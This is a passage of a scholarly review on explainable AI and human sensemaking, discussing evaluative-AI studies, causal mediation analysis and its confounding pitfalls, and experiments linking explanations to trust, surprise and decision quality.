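In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 new participants to explain their choices in writing. The evaluative group used the AI's evidence more than the other groups did on all but two of the houses. These written reasons are an indirect measure of sensemaking, though a more direct one than a trust questionnaire. The evidence could also mislead people. For one house, it pointed clearly to "medium" when the true answer was "high", and all the participants chose "medium".

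Le and colleagues kept the two experiments separate because having to explain a choice makes people think harder, which could have changed their decisions. This was sensible, but the reasons and the Brier scores therefore come from different people, so the experiments can't show that decisions improved because people used more of the evidence.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) is less favourable, reporting that decisions did not improve significantly, people engaged little with the evidence, and their thinking resembled that of people using ordinary AI advice. Miller had foreseen that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. It recommends the approach for fields such as medicine and law, where somebody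 is accountable for the decision and has time to explore the options. Le and colleagues expect experts to use such a tool differently from laypeople. Researchers can test this with *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), a public software package that generates such evidence for images and includes a skin-cancer demonstration.

### Sensemaking shared between people and AI

In evaluative AI, the person still does most of the sensemaking. Gagnon, DeRegt and Lapointe (2025), in *Clarity in Complexity*, give the AI a larger part. They conclude from a review of 114 papers that explainability is a process in which the user and the system construct an explanation together, rather than a property of software. The user asks questions and corrects the system, and the system adapts its explanations to what it has learned about the user. They also want the AI to do some of the sensemaking, for example by building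 several models of a situation, looking for inconsistencies between them, and showing the user data that contradict its first conclusion.

Gagnon and colleagues say that this process helps determine decision quality and also feeds back into the explanations, but they did not test either claim. If they are right, the explanation is partly a result of the user's sensemaking, whereas a mediation model treats it only as a cause.

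Jain (2025), in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, wants developers to train AI agents for this kind of joint work. His example is a physics teacher whose student draws correct diagrams of forces but explains them wrongly. A standard assistant would prescribe another worksheet, but Jain's assistant points out the mismatch and suggests that the vocabulary is confusing the student. The teacher and the assistant test this idea, change the lesson, and both update their picture of the student for the following weeks.

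Jain's new element is the training objective, which would reward an agent for success at the task and subtract penalties for differences between its causal model and the expert's, and between its goals and theirs. An agent could reduce these penalties by deferring to a mistaken expert or by persuading the expert to agree with it. Jain recognizes both dangers and says that the agent must keep its own hypotheses and challenge the expert when the evidence is strong, but he does not say how to train an agent to do this. The paper is a research agenda and reports no trial. It calls for experiments that deliberately disturb the shared model and check whether trust and performance change. These would test the link from shared understanding to decisions more directly than experiments that change an explanation.

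A later paper by the same author, *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026), proposes "premise governance", which adds a rule about when to act. The system keeps a list of the premises behind a decision and labels each one draft, contested, committed or rejected. It blocks an important action until the expert and the system have committed to every premise the action depends on. The expert can override the block, in which case the system logs the risk.

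In this version, the student scores 85 per cent on routine exercises, above the teacher's target of 80, and she prepares to move him on. Her decision rests on the premise that a good score means he can use the idea in new situations. That premise becomes contested when he can't explain the idea in class, and the assistant proposes that he teach it back to her. He fails, and she changes her plan. How the pair responds depends on the kind of conflict. They reframe the goals when the conflict is over goals, investigate when it is over causes, and negotiate when it is over standards of evidence, as it is here.

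Jain predicts that such a system would let people reach decisions of equal quality faster, accept and override advice more appropriately, and reopen settled questions less often. He does not test these predictions in the paper. He also argues that people should judge decisions by their premises and standards of evidence, because outcomes come late and depend partly on luck. This standard is reasonable for teaching, but it makes mediation hard to test. If a good decision is one with explicit, well-supported premises, a system that makes people state their premises improves decisions by definition. A fair test would need a separate measure of the outcome, such as whether a student can solve a new kind of problem a month later.

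*Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (Guan and Rieh, 2026) extends sensemaking to groups. It proposes a workspace in which each person has an AI partner, another agent combines their contributions into a shared picture, and a further agent records who contributed what. If two financial analysts propose competing hypotheses, the workspace would keep both, with their evidence, until the team has compared them. The position paper reports no trial.

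In *Sensemaking AI*, Comes (2026) considers whole networks of people and AI systems, such as those that respond to a disaster. Comes reviewed 101 papers on human-centred AI. In 66 of them, one AI supported one person, and only 22 dealt with teams or with one AI serving many people. Even if software gives each user a clear explanation, it could change which information a whole group shares and what the group regards as the problem.

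Comes sets out three directions for research. Automation should leave room for people to reinterpret a situation, groups should keep control over networks of AI systems, and systems should make their assumptions about values open to revision. She suggests, for example, that an automated system should be able to slow down, show where its information came from, invite dissent and hand the decision back to people. She has not tested these proposals.

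### The objection from feedback

A mediation model has a single arrow from sensemaking to the decision. Comes describes a cycle in which people's goals and preferred solutions change as their understanding changes, which she says contradicts the idea of first defining a problem and then solving it. If she is right, the single arrow could be a mistake.

This difficulty arises only when a loop passes through the decision itself. The dermatologist went back and forth between evidence and hypotheses before she settled on a diagnosis. A researcher can treat all of that as the sensemaking that led to the diagnosis, and so keep the arrow from sensemaking to decision.

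One such loop arises because people make sense of their choices after making them. Suppose a radiologist overrules the software on a hunch and then fills in a questionnaire about her reasoning. She may sincerely report that she compared the old film with the new one, because that is how she now understands her choice. Her answers would correlate with her decision because the decision produced them.

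Decisions also change the evidence available later. If the radiologist orders a CT scan, she will have a better image tomorrow, and if she doesn't, she may never learn that she was wrong. Kaur and colleagues give the example of software that predicts where crime will occur. Police patrol those areas and make arrests there, and the arrests enter the data as evidence that the predictions were right. The officers' understanding of the city then comes partly from their own earlier decisions.

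The standard for a good decision can change as well. Jain's teacher might begin by wanting higher scores and end up wanting deeper understanding. A researcher who judged the teacher's final choice by the original goal would count the improvement in her thinking as a failure.

### Testing one round of the loop

A defender of the mediation claim can reply that a loop becomes a causal chain when its events are put in time order. Monday's sensemaking affects Monday's decision, which affects Tuesday's sensemaking. Zheng and colleagues' loop already has time steps, so a researcher can study one round and test whether a design feature changed the person's sensemaking and whether that change improved the decision that followed.

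For this to work, the researcher has to fix the standard for a good decision in advance and record sensemaking before the person decides, for instance by logging which evidence she opens. Recording it may change her behaviour, as Le and colleagues feared. When a user and a system build an explanation together, the researcher can't assign people to a fixed explanation, but can assign them to a system that does or doesn't accept corrections and treat the conversation that follows as part of the process under study.

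This reply works well for reading scans, where each case has a beginning, an end and usually a right answer, but the result applies only to the round that was tested. A radiologist may learn to spot irregular edges by next year from a tool that slows her down this week, or may become less able to work without a tool that helps her immediately. Adding more rounds is not enough, because by the second round her earlier decisions have influenced how she thinks and which cases she finds difficult.

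The reply is much weaker for the disaster networks that Comes has in mind, where many decisions overlap, people join and leave, and the group works out its goals as it goes along. A researcher could still study one choice, such as where to send a rescue team, as a chain. But the researcher would learn little about how the group came to see that choice as the one it had to make, which is the part of sensemaking that Comes most wants AI to support.

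## How a mediating step is measured and tested

To test one round of the loop, a researcher needs to know which design each participant saw ($X$), how well the participant made sense of the output ($M$), and how good the decision was ($Y$). Suppose a hospital randomly assigns half of its radiologists to software that shows the line about the irregular edge ($X = 1$) and the rest to the same software without the line ($X = 0$). $M$ is each radiologist's score out of 10 on a test about how the software judges spots, and $Y$ is the percentage of scans she reads correctly.

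### The standard method

The researcher fits two equations, each of which also has a constant that doesn't matter here:

$$M = aX + \text{error}$$

$$Y = c'X + bM + \text{error}$$

The number $a$ is how much the line about the edge raises the test score. The number $b$ is how much accuracy rises with each extra point on the test, among radiologists with the same version of the software. The indirect effect is $ab$, the direct effect is $c'$, and the total effect is $c' + ab$. If the line raises the score by 2 points, and accuracy rises 1.5 percentage points with each extra point, the indirect effect is 3 percentage points. If the group with the line is 4 percentage points more accurate overall, the direct effect is the remaining 1 percentage point.

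Researchers usually bootstrap $ab$ to get a margin of error. They draw thousands of samples from the participants, with replacement, recalculate $ab$ in each, and report the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. This range can be lopsided, and *Mediators of outcome in adolescent psychotherapy and their implications for theories* notes that bootstrapped intervals are more accurate than those from methods that assume a normal distribution.

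*A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley, 2010) applies the method to an experiment with 1,801 unemployed workers. Some attended workshops on finding a job, and the others got a booklet of tips. The original researchers expected the workshops to reduce depression by making people more confident about their job search. On five-point scales, the workshops raised confidence by 0.1, and the indirect effect on depression was −0.016, with an interval from −0.03 to −0.002. The total effect was −0.047, but its interval ran from −0.120 to 0.023. The data therefore supported a small indirect effect without clearly showing that the workshops reduced depression. Direct and indirect effects can cancel out, so testing for mediation can be worthwhile even when a new design leaves accuracy unchanged.

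They also define the indirect effect in a way that doesn't depend on the two equations:

$$Y(t, M(1)) - Y(t, M(0))$$

$M(1)$ is the score a radiologist would get with the line about the edge, $M(0)$ is the score she would get without it, and $t$ is the version she uses. For a radiologist who has the line, the formula describes how much her accuracy would change if the line stayed on her screen but her understanding went back to what it would have been without it. Nobody can observe this, because she can't both see the line and have the understanding of someone who never saw it. Any estimate of an indirect effect therefore relies on assumptions as well as data.

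### Why random assignment is not enough

Random assignment makes the two groups of radiologists alike on average, so comparing them gives a fair estimate of $a$ and of the total effect. But the radiologists' test scores are not randomly assigned. Within each group, some score higher because they are more able, more experienced or more interested, and these qualities probably help them read scans too. The estimate of $b$ includes the influence of these qualities along with any real effect of understanding.

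The assumption that rules out confounding between the mediator and the outcome is called sequential ignorability. In a randomised experiment, it means that the mediator is as good as random among people with the same design and the same recorded background. The experiment's data cannot test this assumption. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, conclude that inference about mediators is much harder than psychologists tend to think.

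Confounding can hide a real effect. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, discuss an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The original researchers expected the public-order version to make students care more about order and therefore tolerate the Klan less. But conservative students might both care more about order and be more sympathetic to the Klan, whichever version they saw. Caring about order would then go with tolerance for reasons unrelated to the broadcast, and the regression would understate the effect the researchers were looking for.

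Confounding can also produce an indirect effect where there is none. Let $U$ be a radiologist's ability, with variance 1, and suppose that

$$M = 0.5X + U + \text{noise}$$

$$Y = U + \text{noise}$$

The noise in $M$ also has variance 1. The line about the edge raises understanding by 0.5, but neither the line nor understanding has any effect on accuracy, so the true indirect, direct and total effects are all zero. A researcher who has no measure of ability would get the following results:

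1. Comparing the two groups gives $a = 0.5$, which is correct.
2. Among radiologists with the same software, $M$ has a variance of 2, half of it from ability. $M$ and $Y$ have only ability in common, so their covariance is 1. The regression therefore gives $b = 1/2 = 0.5$, although the true value is 0.
3. The indirect effect comes out as $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.
4. The two groups are equally accurate, so the total effect is 0 and the direct effect has to be −0.25.

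Confounding alone produced both the direct and indirect effects, but because they have opposite signs, the researcher would report competitive mediation. The researcher could easily explain this result by saying that the line helps radiologists understand the software but also makes them trust it too much. A larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains where the negative direct effect comes from, using the example of students who take calculus. The same reasoning applies to radiologists. Suppose two radiologists score 7 on the test, but only one had the line about the edge. The other scored 7 without it, so she is probably more able and probably reads scans better. In the worked example, radiologists with the line have on average 0.25 less ability than radiologists with the same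 score who did not have it, and this difference accounts for the entire direct effect of −0.25.

Simonsohn thinks the problem probably affects the vast majority of published mediation analyses, although statisticians have known about it for more than 40 years. Charles Judd and David Kenny discussed it in 1981. Kenny and Reuben Baron left it out of their 1986 paper, which made the method popular and had over 17,000 citations by 2010.

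A researcher can reduce the bias by testing the radiologists' ability beforehand and adding the result to both equations. In the worked example, a perfect measure of ability would remove the bias completely. This works only for things measured before the radiologists see the explanation. If the line about the edge makes a radiologist trust the software more and check it less, she will learn less about how it fails and miss more of its mistakes, so trust affects both $M$ and $Y$. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto show that controlling for trust doesn't remove this bias without a further assumption. This is a problem for research on explanations because trust is the most obvious rival to understanding as the mediator.

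### Measuring the step in between

Even without confounding, measuring understanding poorly biases the estimate of the indirect effect. Suppose that the line about the edge improves accuracy by 0.5, entirely by improving understanding. If half of the variation in the questionnaire scores within each group is random error, the regression gives an indirect effect of 0.25 and a direct effect of 0.25. The researcher would wrongly conclude that half of the benefit did not come through understanding.

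The equations also work with any variable that comes between $X$ and $Y$. In an example from Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, a virologist would look for a flu vaccine's effect through antibodies, but a social scientist might study the consent form, because parents who read about the risks may not bring their child back for the second dose. Only a theory can determine which of these is the mediator of interest. Similarly, a significant indirect effect through perceived transparency is evidence about sensemaking only if a further argument connects the two.

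*Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* (2025) reports a systematic review of how experiments on explainable AI define and measure cognitive processes. The reviewers included 229 studies out of 26,290 records and developed a tool for judging how precisely each one defined its psychological concepts and turned them into measurements. Their preliminary analyses sort the measures into four groups:

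- trust and reliance
- performance and decision quality
- information processing and workload, which includes mental models and understanding
- attitudes and awareness, such as confidence

Sensemaking does not have its own group. The experiments often measured reliance by what people did, such as how far they moved towards the AI's advice. They usually measured trust by asking people, but rarely with standard questionnaires. The reviewers also found that studies rarely investigated psychological confounders, the problem in the worked example.

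A researcher who wants to measure understanding or sensemaking has four main options.

| Measure | What the researcher records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding | How far people agree with statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave" | People may feel they understand when they don't |
| Prediction tests | Whether people can tell what the AI will do in a new case, or what would change its output | The test makes people study the AI more closely than they would at work |
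| Think-aloud records | What people say while they decide | Talking may change how they think |
| Traces of inspection | Which evidence people open, in what order and for how long | Opening something is not the same as using it |

Self-ratings and prediction tests mostly measure what a person ends up understanding, while think-aloud records and traces come closer to the process of sensemaking.

*Proxy tasks and ratings.* Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave an early warning about the first two measures in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each plate's nutrients, and it was wrong about a quarter of the plates. It explained its decisions for half of the plates by showing four similar plates, and for the other half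 by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. In another, people made the decisions themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw explanations.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Own decision: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
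| Own decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted it more when it showed similar plates. People who made their own decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients, and 63 per cent of them preferred that version, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when using it. A researcher who used trust as a proxy for sensemaking would have picked the design that was worse for spotting errors. The prediction test would have shown no difference between the two designs.

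Self-rated understanding also could not have mediated the 15-point difference in accuracy on the AI's mistakes. It was about the same for both kinds of explanation, so $a$ was close to zero. The trust differences were only about a quarter of a point or less, and the evidence came from one simple task with a simulated AI. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

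Averages like these don't show whether the individuals who say they understand are the ones who do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) compared self-rated understanding with prediction accuracy in an experiment that varied how correct an AI's explanations were. With fully correct explanations, 59 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Participants were much worse at predicting what the AI would do when its explanations were 55 per cent correct, but 37 per cent still agreed that they understood it. Self-ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct and participants predicted the AI accurately. The ratings were therefore least informative when explanations were faulty, which is when researchers most need to know whether people have noticed. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites work in which people's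 ratings of a system's explainability were closely related to their trust but only modestly related to their accuracy.

The order of the questions may also matter. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of software that makes recommendations to groups, asked people to rate their understanding before and after a six-question test of it, and used the later ratings in its analysis. People who have just taken such a test have a better basis for judging what they know. Most studies that rely on a questionnaire alone don't give participants that basis.

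Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, tracked people's expectations by asking for repeated estimates. They had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either an AI or another person, and earned a bonus for good estimates of the partner's score. Without feedback, they expected the AI to get three more questions right than they did, but another person only 0.8 more. Those who saw the real scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly.

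Unlike a single questionnaire, this method shows what people believe about the AI's strengths and how those beliefs change. Kelly and colleagues note that earlier research mostly relied on proxies, such as the joint performance of the person and the AI, which a mediation test already uses as the outcome. Their method measures a person's mental model of the AI but does not show how the person arrived at it.

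*Think-aloud records.* Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people, mainly graduate students, to think aloud as they made the food decisions. Eight preferred the similar plates and ten found them easier to understand, opinions that resembled those of the people who had predicted the AI's decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants pay closer attention to the explanations than people normally would when deciding. The small sample and the participants' different background could also explain the difference. But if they are right, thinking aloud, the method closest to sensemaking theory, changes the sensemaking it records, much as Le and colleagues feared.

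Software can record traces of what the radiologist does without giving her extra work. A log might show that she opened the old film 20 seconds after the box appeared, went back to the new scan, and zoomed in on the edge. This looks like questioning one frame and comparing it with another, but it could also be idle clicking or a search for support for a view she had already settled on. Traces are more informative if the researcher also has her answer from before the AI's output appeared and can check whether she changed her mind after opening the film. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of over 100 papers, describes several studies that asked for this first answer. It points out that giving one makes people think harder about their own decision, so it changes the process too. The comparison between designs is still fair because this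 happens in both groups.

### Designs that would test the claim better

Researchers should measure the mediator before the outcome, but *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* found that 32 of 50 mediation studies, mostly about psychological and behavioural factors, measured both at the same time. An AI experiment has the same problem if it measures the mediator with a questionnaire at the end of the session.

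Measuring the mediator before the outcome isn't enough to establish mediation, however. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) measured its mediator in one writing task and its outcome in the next, but still treats its mediation results as exploratory because it could not rule out unmeasured causes of both. Ability comes before both understanding and the decision, so the worked example would give the same false result even if understanding were measured before the decision.

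A researcher can change the mediator, understanding, directly instead of waiting for it to vary by itself. The hospital could give half of the radiologists in each group an hour's training on when the software fails. If the training improves accuracy, that is much better evidence that understanding affects accuracy than a correlation would be. The training might also make the radiologists more confident or more suspicious, so the other half should get an hour of training on something else.

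Multiplying the effect of the line on understanding by the effect of understanding on accuracy can give the wrong indirect effect if radiologists differ. Suppose the line raises trainees' understanding by 1 point, but their accuracy stays the same because they don't yet know how to use what they learn. Experienced radiologists learn nothing from the line, but each extra point of understanding from training raises their accuracy by 10 percentage points. If the hospital has equal numbers of both, the line raises understanding by an average of 0.5 points, and each extra point of understanding raises accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points. Multiplying these averages gives an indirect effect of 2.5 percentage points, even though the true indirect effect is zero for every radiologist. Reporting results separately for trainees and experienced radiologists would reveal the problem here, but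 only because experience is easy to record.

Bullock and Green (2021), in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, recommend building the test of mediation into the experiment. Simonsohn describes their approach as running several versions of a treatment that should change the mediator by different amounts. The hospital could compare software that shows only the box, software that adds the line about the edge, and software that also shows a similar scan with a different diagnosis. If accuracy and understanding rise together across the three versions, the case for mediation is stronger. That case is weaker if the more detailed versions also look more impressive and so raise trust. The statistical technique used with such designs, instrumental variables, usually assumes no direct effect. Imai, Keele and Tingley object that this assumption rules out other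 mechanisms in advance.

*Sensitivity analysis.* When researchers can't change the mediator, they can still calculate how much confounding would overturn their result. Imai, Keele and Tingley consider a mediation analysis incomplete without this. They use the correlation between the error terms of the two equations, called $\rho$ (rho), which is zero if no unmeasured variable affects both mediator and outcome. Researchers find the value of $\rho$ at which the indirect effect would disappear, and the closer that value is to zero, the more fragile the result. In the job-search experiment, it was −0.165 or −0.245, depending on whether the calculation was for people with or without the workshops. In another study that Imai, Keele and Tingley mention, it was 0.48. In *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI drivers, it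 was only −0.020, so very slight confounding could account for the indirect effect.

There is no fixed threshold for a safe value. In the worked example, if the noise in accuracy also has variance 1, the indirect effect disappears at $\rho = 0.5$, a larger value than in any of the three studies above. The indirect effect is still false, because ability has produced a correlation of exactly 0.5. The analysis shows how strong a confounder would have to be to remove the effect, but researchers need other evidence to judge whether one that strong exists. Measures of ability and experience taken before the session would help, as would data on traits such as general decision-making style, which the 229-study reviewers plan to collect in a pilot experiment.

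Artificial tasks can also limit confounding. Lai and colleagues list experiments in which people choose medicines or recipes for aliens. Participants have no expertise in these tasks, so expertise can't raise both understanding and accuracy, although general ability still can. Lai and colleagues warn that results from such tasks may not carry over to real ones. A radiologist, for example, relies heavily on her expertise to make sense of an AI's output.

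An experiment also needs cases in which the AI is wrong. In the food experiment, accuracy over all the plates works out at about 74 per cent with one kind of explanation and 73 per cent with the other, and the difference between them appears only when the plates are split by whether the AI was right. Tests of how well people understand an AI need such cases too. If software is right on 90 scans out of 100, someone who knows the correct diagnoses but nothing about the software can predict 90 of its outputs. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes a study that avoided this problem by scoring people's predictions only where the model was wrong.

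Testing radiologists on cases where the software is right and cases where it is wrong helps to separate understanding from trust, because extra trust alone should make a radiologist less accurate when the software is wrong. The researcher can therefore estimate the indirect effect separately for each kind of case.

Getting enough AI mistakes to score each participant reliably is difficult. If each radiologist reads 24 scans with software that is right nine times out of ten, she will see only two or three errors, which is too few. Buçinca and colleagues included six AI errors in 24 plates, and Le and colleagues made their AI wrong on half of the houses. Higher error rates make differences easier to measure, but people who notice that software is often wrong may check it far more carefully than they would check a good system at work.

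## Experiments that measured what happens between the explanation and the decision

A few experiments on explanations recorded what participants thought or felt along the way as well as what they decided. None of those below measured sensemaking as the theories define it. They used proxies, mostly ratings that participants gave after deciding, and the results depend a good deal on which proxy the researchers chose.

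### Transparency, trust and responsibility

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge online whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made a first judgement and could change it after seeing the AI's answer. For 102 of them, the screen also showed how much each of a few facts about the car had contributed to the AI's answer. Participants were not told during the task whether they were right. The AI was originally 98 per cent accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data until it was wrong on half of the cars, which is no better than chance.

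The outcome was how often people changed their minds. Over the twelve cars, people on average made 1.0 harmful switches, from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and 0.6 helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. The advice therefore left the average participant with 0.4 fewer correct answers.

After the last car, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was (perceived transparency), how competent the AI was (trust), and how responsible the AI was for the result. Matschak and colleagues then fitted a model in which explanations raise perceived transparency, which affects harmful switches both directly and through the other two ratings. Each coefficient below measures how strongly one variable is associated with another, with the other variables in the model held fixed.

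1. Explanations raised perceived transparency by 0.192.
2. Transparency went with more trust (0.796), and trust with more harmful switches (0.265). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.211.
3. Transparency also went with giving the AI more responsibility (0.664), and that went with more harmful switches (0.327), for an indirect effect of 0.217.
4. Transparency's direct path to harmful switches was −0.255, so it appeared to protect people.
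5. The three parts add up to a total effect of 0.173.

This is competitive mediation, which Matschak and colleagues interpret as a hidden drawback of transparency. An explanation helps people examine the advice, but it also makes the AI seem competent and lets them feel that the AI shares responsibility for the outcome.

However, all of these effects except the first start from transparency, which the experimenters did not assign. Multiplying the total by the first link gives the effect of the explanations themselves along this chain, and $0.192 \times 0.173$ is only about 0.03. If the coefficients are in standard deviations, as their size suggests, that is one extra harmful switch for every eleven people who each judge twelve cars. The raw correlation between seeing explanations and harmful switches was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200.

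The protective direct path is also doubtful. Without adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches (r = 0.139). The path is negative only after the model adjusts for trust in the AI and the responsibility given to it. Calculating the path from the published correlations among the four variables gives −0.26, which almost exactly matches the reported value. Transparency and trust correlated at 0.774, so few people with the same levels of trust and responsibility differ much in how transparent they found the AI.

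An unmeasured trait could produce the negative sign, as ability did in the radiologist example. For instance, participants who tend to follow advice might both rate the AI as competent and switch more often.

Another weakness is that participants gave all three ratings after making all twelve judgements, so switching their answers may have influenced the ratings. Someone who has just changed five answers to match the AI has a reason to rate it as competent. Matschak and colleagues tested a version of the model in which trust and responsibility affect each other, but they don't report one in which switching affects either.

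None of the separate paths from transparency to helpful switches was significant, but its total effect on them was. That effect was 0.174, almost the same as the 0.173 for harmful switches, which was also significant. The paper concludes that transparency encourages reliance more readily than it helps people correct their errors. A simpler reading is that people who found the AI clearer changed their answers more often, whether or not the AI was right. With an AI that is right half the time, that could do about as much good as harm, depending on how often people were right to begin with.

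*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compared charts explaining an AI's output with the same charts accompanied by text from a language model. The text raised perceived understanding and perceived trust, and a mediation analysis attributed the increase in trust to the increase in perceived understanding. Both measures are ratings by the same people, and trust is not a decision, so the result supports at most the first half of the claim that sensemaking mediates between AI design and decision quality. People can also become more confident without making better decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's answers raised confidence but left accuracy at about 49 per cent.

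Trust may also affect sensemaking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied on the AI more also used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26), while people who used the underlying evidence more tended to rely on the AI less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". By this account, distrust makes people look at the evidence, but a questionnaire at the end of a session can't show whether they distrusted the AI before looking or lost trust afterwards.

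### Surprise and self-doubt

In data-frame theory, an unexpected fact makes people question their frame. If explanations improve decisions this way, they should make a wrong output more surprising. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 218 German speakers, who rated how well six applicants fitted a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV and saw an algorithm's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40 per cent too low for the other three.

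Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five qualifications had influenced the score. When the score was wrong, the chart was wrong too, and participants could have noticed this by comparing it with the CV. For one applicant, the chart showed the final school grade as a strong drawback and English as a weakness, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English.

After rating each applicant, participants said on a five-point scale whether the algorithm had returned a value they expected. This item was the only measure of violated expectations, and it averaged 2.74 for accurate scores and 3.36 for wrong ones. The difference of 0.62 accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust. Each extra point of surprise was associated with 0.72 points less trust, so the difference corresponds to 0.45 points less trust ($0.62 \times 0.72$), close to the total effect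 of 0.44.

Surprise explained less of what people did. Their ratings differed from the algorithm's score by 14.65 points when it was accurate and 26.94 when it was wrong, on a scale of 0 to 100. The indirect effect through surprise was 5.32 points, or 43 per cent of that 12.29-point difference. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the remainder may reflect anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have seen. But anchoring would bring ratings closer to a wrong score, so it doesn't easily explain why they were further from it than surprise predicts. Surprise was measured with a single five-point question, a crude measure that may have made the indirect effect look too small.

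Hunsicker and colleagues predicted that explanations would strengthen the link between a wrong score and violated expectations, but found no sign that they did. Participants with explanations did say that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 out of 5). Explanations hardly changed how closely people followed an accurate score, but people who saw an explanation stayed closer to the score when it was wrong. They apparently took the chart as a reason to accept the score, even though it contained the clue that should have raised their doubts.

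This counts against the first link of the claim, at least for researchers who think sensemaking needs a trigger, because the explanation did not produce the surprise that is supposed to start it. Someone who holds the immanent view could reply that participants were making sense of every CV, surprised or not, and that a question about surprise would miss most of that sensemaking.

The evidence has other limits:

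- The mediator comes close to restating the outcome. A participant who has just rated an applicant 30 points above the algorithm's score will naturally say that the score was not what she expected.
- The experiment varied whether outputs were accurate, which is not a design feature in the usual sense. The mediation result describes how people react to errors, and only the comparison between charts and no charts concerns design.
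- The model differs from the one the researchers registered in advance. They had planned to test perceived competence as the mediator and moved surprise to the centre while writing the paper. They explain the change openly and their reasons are sensible, but it makes the result more exploratory than a confirmed prediction.

The finding that explanations drew people towards wrong scores was also exploratory, although the preregistration had mentioned that explanations might persuade people rather than inform them.

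In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a paper in *Information Systems Research*, explanations made people doubt their own ability. The paper is about metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), in particular whether people's confidence matches how well they do. In the first of two experiments, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four flats. For each flat, they could use their own prediction or hand the decision over to an AI without seeing its answer. They had to predict every price either way, so handing over a flat saved them no work.

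Before starting, some of the agents saw charts of how the AI used each feature, such as size or age, across flats in general. This is like a radiologist studying how the software weighs the shape and position of a spot, then choosing which of the day's scans to leave to it.

| Estate agents | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions they expected to get right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Predictions they got right (within 10% of the price) | 10.8% | 14.4% |
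| Flats they handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, all flats | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The explanations reduced the agents' overconfidence from 43 percentage points to 29. The agents also divided the work better. The average error fell by 45 per cent, although the AI alone would have done better still, with an average error of €113,524.

For one of the four flats, agents had to choose whether to rely on themselves or the AI before seeing any details. If the charts had taught them about prices, their own predictions should have improved for these flats too, but they did not. This suggests that the improvement came from agents with explanations getting better at recognising which flats they would get wrong, not from getting better at pricing flats.

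Matching confidence to ability accounted for an estimated 23 per cent of the effect on how often agents used the AI. For the flats they kept, it accounted for 38 per cent of the effect on their errors, with a wide interval of 21 to 133 per cent. The shares were larger in the second experiment, in which people who worked in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans. A mediator based on people's confidence in each case accounted for 104 per cent of the effect on handing over loans and 57 per cent of the effect on how well they divided the work. The share above 100 per cent means that the direct effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

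These percentages are less certain than the basic results. In the first experiment, the mediator is an agent's confidence minus the share of prices the agent later predicted correctly, so it contains part of the outcome. Of the 14-point fall in overconfidence, about 10.5 points came from lower confidence and 3.6 from more accurate predictions, which the agents made after choosing what to hand over. The problem is worst for the 38 per cent figure, because it concerns errors in those same predictions. The percentages also depend on untestable assumptions, as any estimate of an indirect effect does.

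The content of the explanations may also have mattered less than the reminder that the task was hard. Anything that lowers the confidence of overconfident people brings it closer to their ability. In the loan experiment, participants who saw explanations became less confident about both easy and hard loans. Their confidence fell more for the hard ones, so the gap in confidence grew from 2.3 to 5.2 percentage points. In an earlier test, people working without AI had been right about 80.5 per cent of the easy loans and 46.2 per cent of the hard ones, a gap of 34 points. The explanations therefore only slightly improved people's sense of which loans they would get wrong.

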